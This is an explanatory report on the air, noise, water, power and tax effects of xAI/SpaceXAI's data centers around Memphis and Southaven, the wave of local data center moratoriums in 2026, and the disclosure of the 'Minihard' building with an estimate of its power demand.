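Two studies of the Southaven plant give much stronger evidence, but both came too late for the council's first vote. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the nonprofit Carbon Mapper, compared April to July 2026 with the same months of 2025. They used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every daylight hour. Within 10 kilometers of the plant, the average amount of nitrogen dioxide in the column of air rose by half. A TVA gas plant next door emitted about the same amount in both years, and a small drop in wind speed couldn't explain the change. The data run to August 15, three days before the vote.

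Qiang and colleagues, at two universities in Hong Kong, used TEMPO and a European satellite and found almost the same increase, about 49 percent within 5 kilometers. They compared Southaven with 655 other urban locations, and no other place had an increase as unusual in any year since 2020. The increase grew as turbines arrived, shrank with distance and extended downwind. About 116,000 people lived in the affected area. Roughly two-thirds lived in Tennessee, and 76 percent were Black. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitors were 25 and 28 kilometers away. The company said in August that "current monitoring" showed local air met EPA standards, but there were no official nitrogen dioxide readings from these neighborhoods to support that statement.

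The two satellite teams agree on what happened to the air but not on how much the turbines emitted:

- Gauld and colleagues estimated 870 kilograms of NOx an hour after February 2026, about 19 times the rate that Mississippi's permit allows for the 41 permanent turbines. They measured the plume from space and then multiplied the result by 1.78, because their method had underestimated emissions by that factor at seven power plants with known output.
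- Qiang and colleagues estimated 216 kilograms an hour from April to July. They started from the list of turbines, the emission rate of each model and how much the turbines ran, and checked the result against deliveries of gas to the site.

The lower figure is probably more accurate. The satellite estimate of 870 kilograms an hour equals about 8,400 tons a year, well above the 4,400 to 5,300 tons that 59 turbines would emit running nonstop at their expected rates. Either the estimate is too high or the turbines perform much worse than their specifications. Gas deliveries and tests of similar turbines elsewhere suggest that the estimate is too high. Even the lower figure is about five times what the permanent plant may emit.

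The turbines' estimated effect on health isn't trivial, but it is smaller than the rhetoric about them might suggest. Qiang and colleagues calculated that the fleet causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year, or 8.5 using a more recent study of how fine particles affect mortality. They counted only the particles that form from NOx, leaving out ozone, the particles that turbines emit directly, and asthma. Because these particles form slowly as the air travels, half of the deaths occur more than about 150 kilometers away. Tennessee has 35 percent of the deaths and Mississippi, which authorized the turbines, has 18 percent. Fitting SCR to the turbines that lack it would prevent about 88 percent of all the deaths.

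The permanent plant is unlikely to end the argument. In February, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) publicized an estimate that those 41 turbines would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage a year. Qiang and colleagues estimated the damage from the much dirtier temporary fleet at $49 million. The two estimates must cover different pollutants or rest on different assumptions, so the difference between them doesn't show how much damage the new plant will avoid.

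### Noise

The noise complaints are about the Southaven power plant, which stands between two neighborhoods. Residents describe a constant drone that carries through their walls. The company built a $7 million sound wall, but Scientific American's reporter thought it did little. In March 2026 the acoustics firm Roland, Woolworth & Associates reported that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, depending on the distance. That is 20 to 40 decibels above the background, by the usual rule of thumb that an increase of ten decibels sounds twice as loud.

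On June 8, Logsdon, Jason Haley and Preston Herrington filed a class action in federal court in Mississippi against the company, SpaceX and MZX Tech, alleging lost sleep and falling property values. Logsdon told Scientific American that the noise keeps her children up at night. Two Southaven aldermen expected some relief from the permanent plant because the company had promised to put its turbines inside a quieter building. The loudest equipment serving Colossus 2 was in Mississippi, so the case for noise limits in Memphis was partly preventive.

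### Water and the recycling plant

In 2024 the utility expected Colossus 1 to need about a million gallons of water a day, Michigan Public reported. By 2026 the company had asked MLGW for up to 3.7 million gallons a day for its two Memphis sites, according to Wittenberg and Willson (2026), in *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*. Actual use may be well below that maximum because Colossus 2 has air-cooled chillers, which need little water.

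All of Memphis's drinking water comes from the Memphis Sand Aquifer, a layer of sand beneath a thick bed of clay. The clay keeps polluted shallow groundwater out, but it has gaps. A 2023 study by the University of Memphis and MLGW counted six known gaps and 36 suspected ones. Heavy pumping near a gap can draw shallow water down into the aquifer. Colossus 1 is near a closed TVA power station whose coal ash ponds contain arsenic, although TVA maintains that the ash has not affected the aquifer. The location of the utility's wells may therefore matter more than the total amount it pumps. Daniel Larsen, an earth scientist at the University of Memphis, told Wittenberg and Willson that researchers lacked current independent data on the groundwater near Colossus 1.

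The recycling plant would have reduced the pumping. The city's utility, MLGW, had been planning such a plant before xAI arrived, and officials asked the company for help. A State of Tennessee permit fact sheet (2025) describes a plant that could take up to 13.5 million gallons of treated sewage a day from a city facility. In March 2026, SpaceX's Gwynne Shotwell said at the White House that recycling would protect about 4.7 billion gallons of the aquifer a year, or nearly 13 million a day. Most of that saving could not come from the company, because it had requested 3.7 million gallons a day for both sites and Colossus 2 was never going to connect to the plant. The rest of the saving depended on the TVA power station and the steel mill that had agreed to use the water, or on future customers.

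Construction of the plant began in October 2025, and the company expected to finish in the fall of 2026, but it stopped work in April. Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 had to come first. Doug McGowen, who runs MLGW, pointed instead to the cost, which the company had estimated at $80 million and the utility, in their first conversation, at about $200 million. Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer told the council that finishing the plant would take another $100 million. A month after work stopped, Anthropic agreed to pay for computing capacity, and less than three days of those payments would cover that amount. So a shortage of money can't fully explain a delay that lasted through the summer.

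In early June the company's representatives told House committee staff that the pause would delay construction by four months, which implied a restart in August. About two weeks later, Mayor Young announced that the company would resume construction by the first quarter of 2027, a date Wastewater Digest also reported.

Young had written in an April message from the City of Memphis that "completion is not optional". But his office told Wittenberg and Willson that the city could not require construction of a private project that had received no public incentives. The city also could not use its right to buy back the land, which applied only if construction had not begun. When council members pressed the city attorney, Tannera George Gibson, she acknowledged that Memphis was relying on "goodwill and corporate partnership".

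### Electricity and household bills

WPLN reported that by July 2026 Colossus 1 was drawing about 300 megawatts from TVA through MLGW, twice what TVA's board had approved in 2024. By the ratios given earlier, that is enough for 150,000 to 240,000 homes. Colossus 2 has about three times the computing power and runs mainly on the Southaven turbines. Replacing those turbines with electricity from TVA would reduce the air pollution they cause but increase demand on the local grid.

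Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was spending $35 million on a substation for its grid connection. The City of Memphis message repeats the mayor's position that the company, not ratepayers or taxpayers, pays for the infrastructure it needs. TIME reported that Musk also agreed to supply large batteries that could support the grid when demand is high.

A company can pay for its own substation and still raise household bills. If TVA has to build plants or buy expensive electricity to serve large new customers, it may recover the cost through rates across its region, where it serves about 10 million people. xAI signed a White House pledge in March 2026 to cover the costs of its own power, but the pledge has no enforcement mechanism. Measuring xAI's effect on Memphis bills would require separating it from everything else that changes TVA's rates, and there was little evidence that the company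 had raised bills or that it hadn't.

### Taxes and jobs

The case for the data centers rested heavily on property tax, which Memphis collects in full because xAI never asked for the usual reduction. TIME reported a projection of $25 million or more a year for the city, while a supporter of the project whom Hardiman quoted in 2025 cited $32 million. Both forecasts were made before Colossus 2 was complete. The amount could rise as xAI builds more, but processors lose value quickly, so the tax on equipment may shrink unless the company keeps replacing them.

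Under the city's community benefits ordinance, a quarter of this revenue, up to a total of $100 million, goes to projects in zip codes within five miles of two of the company's sites. One percent is for environmental work. At $25 million a year in tax, the neighborhoods would get a little over $6 million annually, and the fund would take 16 years to reach its limit. At $32 million, it would take 12 to 13 years. The money comes from tax the company owes anyway, so it reduces what is left for the rest of the city's budget. The company also made separate commitments, including renovations at four schools near its data centers.

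Southaven's mayor estimated in January 2026 that the expansion there would bring the city, the county and the schools about $60 million in additional revenue. The city's share in 2028 would equal nearly a quarter of its main operating budget, which helps explain why local officials found the project hard to refuse.

The same estimate included just over 100 jobs for an investment of more than $20 billion, or roughly $200 million per job. Data centers need many workers during construction and few afterward. The Electrolux factory that became Colossus 1 had laid off about 500 people when it closed, but it had received $188 million in subsidies and lasted less than a decade. Supporters could reasonably say that Memphis had given xAI no such subsidy, so the city risked less if the jobs never came.

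Many of the favorable claims about xAI's benefits came from the Greater Memphis Chamber. By the summer of 2025, xAI had become the Chamber's biggest investor, and the Chamber's main conference room had xAI's name on it.

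## January to August 2026: data center pauses in Tennessee and the rest of the country

The Memphis proposal came fairly late. New Orleans stopped approving data centers in January 2026, and by early August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Most of these local governments wanted time to write standards, not a permanent ban. State governments were more hesitant. At least 15 states had considered a statewide pause, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center report that S&P Global summarized, but few governors or legislators seemed keen to follow New York, which had adopted one.

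### Counting the pauses

Published counts differ widely, mostly because the trackers count different things. In April, the U.S. Data Center Moratorium Tracker listed 69 jurisdictions. Deseret News (2026) described all 69 as having active moratoriums, most of them for six to 12 months. But *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* (Tom's Hardware) broke the list down into 50 active pauses, four permanent bans and a remainder that included proposals and expired pauses. The tracker had added 14 bans since March.

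Local governments adopted more than 300 data center pauses and bans between 2023 and the end of June 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). The vast majority were adopted in 2026, so there were probably a few dozen at the start of the year.

In August, the National League of Cities, which represents municipal governments, released a tracker listing at least 76 cities, counties and towns that had tried to adopt a data center pause or permanent ban. The list included failed attempts, but Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) noted that most had succeeded. The list was far from complete, since a separate Georgia Tech tracker had found almost 40 local pauses in Georgia alone, about half the League's national total.

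The two latest counts are much higher. GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings, listed 632 jurisdictions on September 10, according to *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026). On October 7, ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counted only places that had passed a moratorium or a ban. The two counts used different methods, so the lower October figure isn't evidence that places lifted their pauses. GatherGov draws on meeting records from thousands of places, so it may find small towns that others miss, but it may also include some pauses that never took effect. Even so, the counts together suggest that local governments had adopted several hundred pauses by the time the Memphis council first voted in August.

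So far, these pauses have delayed little construction. In October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, against 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. One reason may be that many places paused data centers before anybody had proposed one there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) described this trend as a new phase in the politics of the industry. A count of delayed projects leaves out any that developers quietly moved elsewhere, so the real effect is probably somewhat larger.

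### How the pauses differed

Several councils acted because they learned of projects that their zoning codes didn't clearly cover. In New Orleans, a company called MS Solar Grid Data had not yet applied to build, but it had met with residents about a site near Interstate 10 for what it called a "prefabricated office building for computers". The council's president, JP Morrell, wanted to avoid repeating the city's experience with short-term rentals, which it had regulated only after they were widespread, according to Axios' *New Orleans City Council moves toward data center ban*.

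Lexington, Kentucky, is a closer match for Memphis. Its council paused data centers days after a newspaper reported that a developer had bought a former Lexmark property. Council member Liz Sheehan said such sales don't need the council's approval, "so we found out when the public found out" (LexingtonKY.news, *Council temporarily halts data center development in Fayette County*, 2026).

| Place | Adopted | Length | Size threshold | Exemptions | Trigger |
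|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | January 28, 2026 | One year, extendable | None | None reported | Proposed site in New Orleans East |
| Minneapolis | May 2026 | Six months, to November 21 | None outside downtown | Downtown sites under 350,000 square feet | Growth of the AI industry |
| Tulsa | 2026 | To December 31, or until new zoning rules | None reported | First two phases of Project Anthem | Doubts about how the code classified very large data centers |
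| Seattle | 2026 | Extendable by six months | Over 20 megavolt-amperes | Smaller data centers | Five proposed sites needing 369 megawatts |
| Lexington | June 9, 2026 | To October 31 | None | None reported | Sale of a former Lexmark property |
| Knoxville | July 7, 2026 | One year | "Large" data centers | Smaller data centers | None pending; the mayor asked for it |
| Nashville | July 2026 | To December 1 | None | None reported | Proposed sites by the zoo and at Fisk University |
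| Savannah | Proposed August 27, 2026 | 155 days, extendable | 10 megawatts | Smaller data centers, except in large converted buildings | No single project named |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | 2026 | 18 months | 25 megawatts | Smaller data centers | Electricity demand and utility rates |

A pause on every data center is the easiest to write and enforce, and a developer can't avoid it by planning a slightly smaller building. But it stops small facilities that nobody objects to. The Seattle City Council set a threshold because the city's smaller data centers process data for hospitals, universities and 911 call centers. The threshold is in megavolt-amperes, which measure the load that electrical equipment has to carry. For a data center, this is close to its demand in megawatts.

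A threshold in megawatts addresses what residents tend to worry about, because the power supply and cooling a data center needs both depend on its demand in megawatts. But a company can get around the threshold by dividing a large project into several small ones. Montgomery County dealt with this by applying its threshold to the combined demand of a group of facilities.

Floor area is easier for planning staff to check, because it is on the site plan, but it is a poor guide to how much power a building will use. The original warehouse at Colossus 2 is only about a quarter larger than the main building at Colossus 1, yet by August the Colossus 2 site used nearly three times as much power for computing. Part of that difference comes from further construction at Colossus 2, but much of it comes from the equipment the company installed.

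Daily Planet DC's *Minneapolis City Council approves six-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026) describes a pause on data centers over 350,000 square feet, but smaller ones are exempt only if they are downtown. Downtown property values had fallen for five years, and a building there with an AI data center had just sold for $235 million, more than eight times its assessed value. The sponsors had wanted a one-year pause with no exemptions but settled for less, and the measure passed 8 to 5. It also covered expansions of existing data centers, which would matter a great deal in a city like Memphis.

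Savannah's city staff recommended that the council approve the proposed pause. It would have blocked data centers of 10 megawatts or more and the conversion of warehouses and large industrial buildings of at least 200,000 square feet, according to the agenda item, City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026). Of the pauses in the table, Savannah's most closely matches what Musk's company did around Memphis, where it converted three buildings that were each about four or five times that size.

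The other main choice was when the pause should end. Tulsa's ends on December 31 or when the city adopts new zoning rules, whichever comes first. Morgan reported in *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction* that some councilors had wanted a shorter pause because they feared developers would think the city was "closed for business". Ending a pause when the rules are ready addresses that fear, since a city that works quickly can reopen early. A fixed date is still useful, because without one a council that never agreed on rules would in effect have banned data centers. But a pause with only a fixed date can run out before the rules are done, and then developers can apply under the old code again.

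Some cities were also wary of the word "moratorium". Birmingham's staff called their proposal a "suspension" to signal that the city was open to development, Bloomberg Government reported, although the legal effect would have been much the same.

### Nashville and the zoo

The Nashville dispute was the best known of the Tennessee cases and continued through the summer. DC Blox, an Atlanta data center developer, planned to spend more than $700 million on a site of about 23 acres next to the Nashville Zoo. Fortune (2026) reported that the zoo breeds endangered clouded leopards and keeps Amur leopards, of which fewer than 200 remain in the wild. Fisk University, a few miles away, had separately announced plans for a data center on its campus.

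Nashville's zoning code did not define data centers. The city treated the DC Blox project as an office, which the existing zoning allowed, as Birmingham's code would have. Courtney Johnston, who represents the area on the Metro Council, used a rare procedure to challenge that decision, according to Axios' *Opposition to data center near Nashville Zoo grows as city plays catch-up* (2026). She argued that the project was closer to a telecommunications facility. The zoo filed its own appeal.

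The country singer Brad Paisley called the planned building an "enormous monstrosity" and urged people to sign a petition against it. The Washington Examiner's *Nashville Zoo data center faces stark opposition from community* reported more than 400,000 signatures in June, and the petition had more than 500,000 by early August. Many of the signers probably lived elsewhere, given how widely the campaign spread. But hundreds of residents came to the council's meetings, and a public hearing on July 7 lasted seven hours, according to *Metro Council Moves Forward With Crackdown on Data Centers* (Akers, 2026).

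On June 2, Johnston introduced a bill to pause permits until November 1 or until new rules took effect. Another council member, Rollin Horton, introduced the rules at about the same time. Cortese, who co-sponsored both, expected the rules to take several months and presented the pause to constituents as protection in the meantime (*Data Center Moratorium and Zoning Framework*, 2026). But the council passed both at the same meeting in July, less than two months later. It kept the pause, now set to end on December 1, so that members could refine the rules before anybody built under them.

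The new zoning rules, which the council passed unanimously, go well beyond a definition. BTW Media, News Channel 5 and WPLN's *Nashville passes first regulations on data centers* describe these main requirements:

- Data centers over 500,000 square feet are prohibited. Smaller ones need a special exception and a public hearing.
- New data centers belong mainly in heavy industrial areas, at least half a mile from homes, schools, parks and other sensitive places, including zoos.
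- Cooling systems must be closed-loop, meaning that they reuse the same water, and at least 15 percent of the electricity must be renewable.
- Operators may burn fossil fuels on site only in a defined emergency.
- Developers must notify nearby residents, report their use of water and power, and publish a compliance report every year.

The emergency rule differs most from what had happened in Memphis, where temporary turbines had powered Colossus 1 for months. In a letter to city officials, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, asked them to add a 25-megawatt limit on backup generation from fossil fuels, so that companies couldn't use the emergency provisions to run private power plants. The turbines at Colossus 1 had reached 421 megawatts. Richard Massey, a Memphis activist, cited his experience with xAI and urged Nashville to also require environmental impact studies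 and quarterly reports on power demand.

DC Blox bought the land beside the zoo for $23 million the week before the July vote. It maintained that it had a vested right to build under the old rules because it had applied for permits before the new rules existed. News Channel 5 reported that, according to the zoo, the pause had at least frozen the company's permits to demolish the old office buildings and start construction. But the pause would end in December, and after that the outcome would depend on whether the new rules applied to the project.

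The company cut the plan shown on its website from two buildings to one. According to Praino (2026), in *Nashville Zoo Rejects DC Blox Data Center MOU*, the company then offered to give up its expansion plans and donate part of the land to the zoo, but the zoo turned the offer down.

Mayor Freddie O'Connell had meanwhile proposed using eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use with compensation. The council approved the proposal 27 to 5 early on August 5, according to CoStar News' *Nashville uses eminent domain to block data center near zoo* (2026). The vote authorized the city to acquire the site by negotiation or by condemnation, the court process for a forced purchase, according to TechRadar's *Nashville will use 'eminent domain' to block a $700 million data center*. In court, Nashville would have to prove that taking the property was necessary. DC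 Blox sued the city in federal court, arguing that the pause and the other measures unlawfully singled it out.

On December 3, Nashville's Board of Zoning Appeals ruled that DC Blox could not proceed under the old rules, as Montesinos reported in *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center* (2026). The company's attorney had argued that a developer's rights vest when it applies, while the zoo's attorney argued that they vest only when the city issues a building permit. The board unanimously decided that DC Blox had not established a vested right, according to The Nashville Focal's *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026). The half-mile buffer therefore applies to the site, although the company could still take the matter to court.

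Nashville's pause seems to have worked mainly because it began before DC Blox started building. The company had only a site and a set of applications at that point. If the city had waited until construction was under way, the company's claim to a vested right would have been much stronger, and buying the site would have cost more.

### Knoxville and the smaller counties

Knoxville acted without a dispute. On July 7, the council approved Mayor Indya Kincannon's request for a one-year pause on large data centers. The city had no proposals pending and called the pause "a proactive step" in *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Its zoning code, too, lacked a definition of data centers. City staff and the joint planning agency for Knoxville and Knox County were to recommend changes during the pause.

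Knox, Warren and Coffee counties also adopted pauses, Memphis Flyer reported the day before the Memphis council's first vote. Warren and Coffee are largely rural counties southeast of Nashville. With Nashville and Knoxville, that made at least five local governments in Tennessee with pauses.

The Knox County pause covers land just outside Knoxville, where the city's own pause could not apply. Nashville and Lexington each have a single government for the city and county, so one vote covers both. Memphis, like Knoxville, has separate city and county governments. Knoxville's example suggests that two separate pauses can work, as long as both governments want one.

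### Pauses that ran out

By December 2026, several of the shorter pauses had reached their original end dates. Nashville let its pause expire on December 1, although community groups had urged the council to extend it because of concerns about enforcement and the environment. The city's main data center rules were already in force. The council was still working on a bill that would require operators to plan for closing and dismantling their data centers, and expected to return to it in February, according to Akers in *Council advances retirement incentives, data center regulations*.

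Charlotte's council voted unanimously in late October to extend its 150-day pause into 2027, because members were waiting for several things before they could make permanent rules, above all for the state to act, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). In November, Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 30, 2027. Marshalltown, Iowa, had set a four-month pause from August. In November its council debated the proposed zoning rules for more than three hours, then sent part of them back to the planning commission, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

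Four or five months is often too short to finish the rules. Nashville did it in less time, but its council already had a draft when it proposed the pause, and thousands of people were pressing it to finish. A longer pause doesn't guarantee better rules. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argued that a pause works only if officials use the time to collect data, make information public and bring the industry and residents together.

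### The November ballot measures

On November 3, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centers that passed and 13 in favor of them that failed. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

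The 27 included five complete bans and 12 partial ones, some of which apply only to large data centers. Three places in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts or use over 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected a change from residential to industrial zoning that would have allowed data centers in four areas.

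Voters had also favored limits in all six local votes held earlier in 2026, bringing the total to 46 of 47, but the places that voted aren't a fair sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures in November, and Tennessee had none. Several measures reached the ballot through citizens' initiatives, which people tend to organize where opposition is already strong. Nine of the 41 were non-binding, so they had no direct effect on any project. National polling also shows opposition, though by a smaller margin. In a March Gallup survey that Daily Planet DC cited, seven in 10 Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, and only 7 percent were strongly in favor.

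More cities acted within days of the election. Boise, Idaho, paused what its mayor called "mega data centers" on November 10, with immediate effect, although the city had no applications for one.

### What was different about Memphis

In most of these places, the data centers that worried people had not been built. In New Orleans a company was talking to residents, in Lexington there was a property sale, and Knoxville and Boise had no specific project. Seattle adopted its pause in response to five proposed data centers with a combined demand of 369 megawatts. By August, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 were using almost 1,300 megawatts for computing alone, more than three times the Seattle total, and the Memphis council's vote could not undo their approvals.

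Memphis also had limited control over its existing data centers. The National League of Cities lists it as one of four cities with a comprehensive development agreement, but Memphis had only a land sale, a rule about how to spend some of the company's taxes and a set of promises. St. Louis, another of the four, negotiated about $15 million in community benefits for a proposed data center, along with targets for hiring, wages and transparency. It could ask for these because the developer still needed something from the city.

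How a pause treated expansions therefore mattered more in Memphis than elsewhere. SpaceXAI could add computers inside its existing buildings or put up new buildings on industrial land it already owned. A pause on new approvals could do little to stop the added computers, and it could stop the new buildings only if the council acted before staff issued the permits.

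## July 29, 2026: Musk discloses a fourth data center

On July 29, 2026, Musk replied to drone footage that an X user had posted of a new building under construction beside Colossus 2 on Tulane Road. "To the right is Minihard", he wrote. The building would hold the same 220,000 Nvidia GB300 processors as Macroharder, the data center in Southaven, "but in an improved, much denser configuration", according to the text that Broadband Breakfast quoted. Each processor would have a network card that moves 800 gigabits a second. Musk's announcement did not include an address, opening date or power figure.

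The reply went up at 6:44 p.m. Memphis time, according to the timestamp in *Minihard, Explained* (Basenor, 2026), a blog post from a shop that sells Tesla accessories. Early the next afternoon, *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center* (Hardiman, 2026) reported that Musk "appeared to acknowledge" a new data center. Nobody mentioned Minihard on the company's August 4 earnings call. SpaceX (2026) told investors that it had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of June and expected more than 2 by the end of the year. Musk expected the total at the end of 2027 to be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5. Minihard was small by comparison, which may be why the company hadn't formally announced it.

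Local officials took the disclosure more seriously. On August 17, State Rep. Justin Pearson said in a statement to the Memphis Flyer that the company had built a fourth data center "right under our noses". Smiley told the council the next day that neither its members nor residents had known about the project, and that the council "deserves to be treated with respect", Wittenberg reported. Swearengen-Washington talked more about what the city had not yet studied than about secrecy, and said it owed residents a full review of noise, environmental effects and strain on infrastructure, according to Word In Black's *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk's Data Center Boom* (2026).

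### The March permit application

The building had been public knowledge since March 3, when The Daily Memphian published *XAI files $659 million building permit* (2026). According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI plans $659M expansion at Memphis supercomputer site*, the company applied to put up a four-story building of about 312,000 square feet, roughly 75 feet high, on a 79-acre parcel at 5414 Tulane Road, next to Colossus 2. xAI did not disclose in the application what the building was for.

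There were earlier signs that the company was planning another data center. The new building would cost eight times what the company paid in 2025 for the warehouse next door and its land, but have less than a third of the warehouse's floor space. At about $2,100 per square foot, it would be unusually expensive for offices or storage. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, also said at the White House in March that the company's promise to supply its own power would apply to "every additional data center as well".

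The $659 million on the permit is about 3 percent of the project's likely total cost. Epoch AI expects the capital cost of the Colossus 2 campus to rise by about $22 billion when its third building is finished, and most of that must be for chips and other equipment.

SpaceX's prospectus for its stock offering was probably describing Macroharder, so it was probably not an earlier disclosure of Minihard. The company told investors that the next phase at Colossus 2 would add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 megawatts. Musk gave the same number of processors for Macroharder in his reply, and Epoch AI matched the passage to capacity that was already in place by mid-June, when the third building had only half a roof. Broadband Breakfast, however, thought the passage likely referred to Minihard.

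### In what sense it was a surprise

The application went to the joint city-county planning office, the only part of city government known to have had it. Because the parcel is industrial land, staff could approve the building by right, without a council vote. The company already owned the land, so the council had no sale to vote on either. It isn't clear whether anyone in the office told the council or the mayor. Building officials would probably have recognized a data center once they checked the electrical drawings, whatever the application left out.

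Smiley and Pearson were therefore right that nobody had told the public about a fourth data center. If they also meant that the construction was hidden, that claim is less convincing. Colossus 1 had been much more secret in 2024, and a council member who read the local business news in March 2026 would have known that the company was planning something very expensive beside Colossus 2. But that news did not give the building's purpose, so it was a poor substitute for public notice. The city's rules required nothing better.

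In early July, before Musk's post, The Tri-State Defender reported that council members were discussing zoning rules for data centers, including landscaping, buffers, setbacks and the equipment a site could have. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton wanted "some guardrails" and said the city needed to be aggressive. Members also wanted to avoid burdening small data centers, such as those that support St. Jude, the children's hospital. Musk's post seems to have given the sponsors a reason to stop approvals while they worked on the rules.

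### Built, being built or planned

Hardiman's headline and Pearson's statement described the data center as already built. Wittenberg wrote that the company was building it. Broadband Breakfast reported that the company was "preparing to construct" it, and Cleanroom Technology's *Musk confirms fourth SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis* referred to "plans".

The fourth data center was under construction in August. Epoch AI's satellite images show its roof half finished on June 15. Musk wrote about the processors in the future tense, and *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) listed the building as under construction on September 4. The construction status mattered for the August debate because a city has much less power over a half-finished building with permits than over a plan.

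Minihard's state in December is harder to establish. Baxtel's *xAI*, an entry in an industry directory, labels it "operational", but the text below still describes the building as a planned investment, so the label is weak evidence. Epoch AI projected completion in late February 2027. Musk's company often builds faster than outsiders expect, so some of the processors could be running before then. Minihard was probably structurally well advanced by December but not yet running at full capacity.

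### How much power Minihard would need

Musk gave the number of processors but not their power demand, so it has to be calculated. SpaceX's stock filing, as quoted by Epoch AI, describes an earlier group of 110,000 GB300s that needs 220 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per processor, including its share of the server around it. Nvidia sells these processors in racks of 72, which would each need about 144 kilowatts. The analysis by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues supports a figure of this size. They matched roughly 200 megawatts of cooling to about 110,000 GB200s, the previous model, which works out to about 1.8 kilowatts each.

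For Minihard, 220,000 processors would fill about 3,056 racks, and 3,056 racks at 144 kilowatts need 440 megawatts.

Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two of these processors and a conventional chip that manages them. If Musk meant 220,000 modules, the building would hold 440,000 processors in about 6,111 racks, and they would need 880 megawatts.

Epoch AI's projection for the campus helps decide between the two. Epoch AI expects power for computing to rise by 585 megawatts, from 946 to 1,531, when the third building, which appears to be Minihard, is complete. These figures include computing equipment besides the processor servers, which adds about 14 percent, so the results above must be raised by the same percentage for comparison.

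| What "GB300" means | Processors | Racks of 72 | Power for processor servers | Power for all computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | 220,000 | 3,056 | 440 megawatts | About 500 megawatts |
| A module with two processors | 440,000 | 6,111 | 880 megawatts | About 1,000 megawatts |
| Epoch AI's projection for the third building | Not given | Not given | Not given | 585 megawatts |

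The one-processor reading fits much better. It is also consistent with the prospectus, which lists "over 400" megawatts for 220,000 GB300s. The remaining gap of about 85 megawatts isn't surprising, since Epoch AI worked from building plans and cooling equipment rather than Musk's count. Epoch AI estimates that the campus will get about 540 megawatts of extra cooling, which falls between the two figures.

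So Minihard would probably need 500 to 585 megawatts for computing. Cooling would add to that. If it added a fifth, which is only an assumption, the total would be 600 to 700 megawatts. Even 500 megawatts would supply 250,000 to 400,000 homes, by the ratios given earlier, and is about one and a half times what Colossus 1 uses for computing.

Minihard would hold as many processors as Macroharder in less than two-fifths of the floor space, so the "mini" in its name fits only the size of the building. The building would be small enough for Minneapolis's downtown exemption, but its power demand would be about 50 times Savannah's proposed threshold.

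It is also unclear where all the electricity would come from. Strebig reported that the power plant in Southaven was expected to supply future data centers nearby on both sides of the state line. With Minihard, the campus would need about 1.4 to 1.5 gigawatts for computing alone, more than the permanent plant's 1.2 gigawatts. Once the temporary turbines are gone, the company would need more permanent turbines, more electricity from the grid, or both.

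### Why the counts differ

Minihard is the fourth data center only if each building is counted separately and Colossus 1, several miles away, is included. One week before Musk's post, Reuters' *SpaceX plans Texas data center expansion, The Information reports* (2026) said the company had two data centers in the Memphis area, totaling about 1 gigawatt. The day after the post, Hardiman's *SpaceXAI buys 10 acres in Southaven* (2026) counted three on the campus at the state line, including Minihard but not Colossus 1. The Memphis Flyer also reported three in August, but it was counting data centers in operation across the whole area, so it probably meant Colossus 1, Colossus 2 and Macroharder.

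| Site | Other names | Address | State in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Colossus | 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, Memphis | Operating |
| Colossus 2 | Macrohard | 5420 Tulane Road, Memphis | Operating |
| Southaven data center | Macroharder, MACROHARDRR | 2400 Stateline Road, Southaven | Disputed |
| Minihard | Probably Epoch AI's "Building 3" | 5414 Tulane Road, Memphis | Under construction |

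Much of the confusion comes from the name "Colossus 2", which sources use differently. Strebig used it for the converted warehouse at 5420 Tulane Road. According to Baxtel, SpaceX's prospectus uses it for a cluster that includes the Southaven building. Epoch AI also treats the campus as one site with several buildings, so its 946 megawatts for Colossus 2 probably includes Macroharder. If so, adding Macroharder to that figure would count it twice, and Macroharder was at least partly running by June, although Strebig still listed it as under construction in September. Minihard isn't in the 946 megawatts, but it appears to be in the 1,531 megawatts that Epoch AI projects for 2027.

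The name "Macrohard" is similarly ambiguous. Musk uses it for the first building at Colossus 2, apparently as a joke about Microsoft, but it is also the name of a software project that xAI started with Tesla.

In the op-ed that Word In Black quoted, Pearson put the four data centers at 2 gigawatts. Epoch AI's projections for Colossus 1 and the state-line campus total almost 1.9 gigawatts before cooling, so Pearson's figure is reasonable for the finished sites. It was too high for August, when Minihard wasn't running.

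### The next sites, in Southaven

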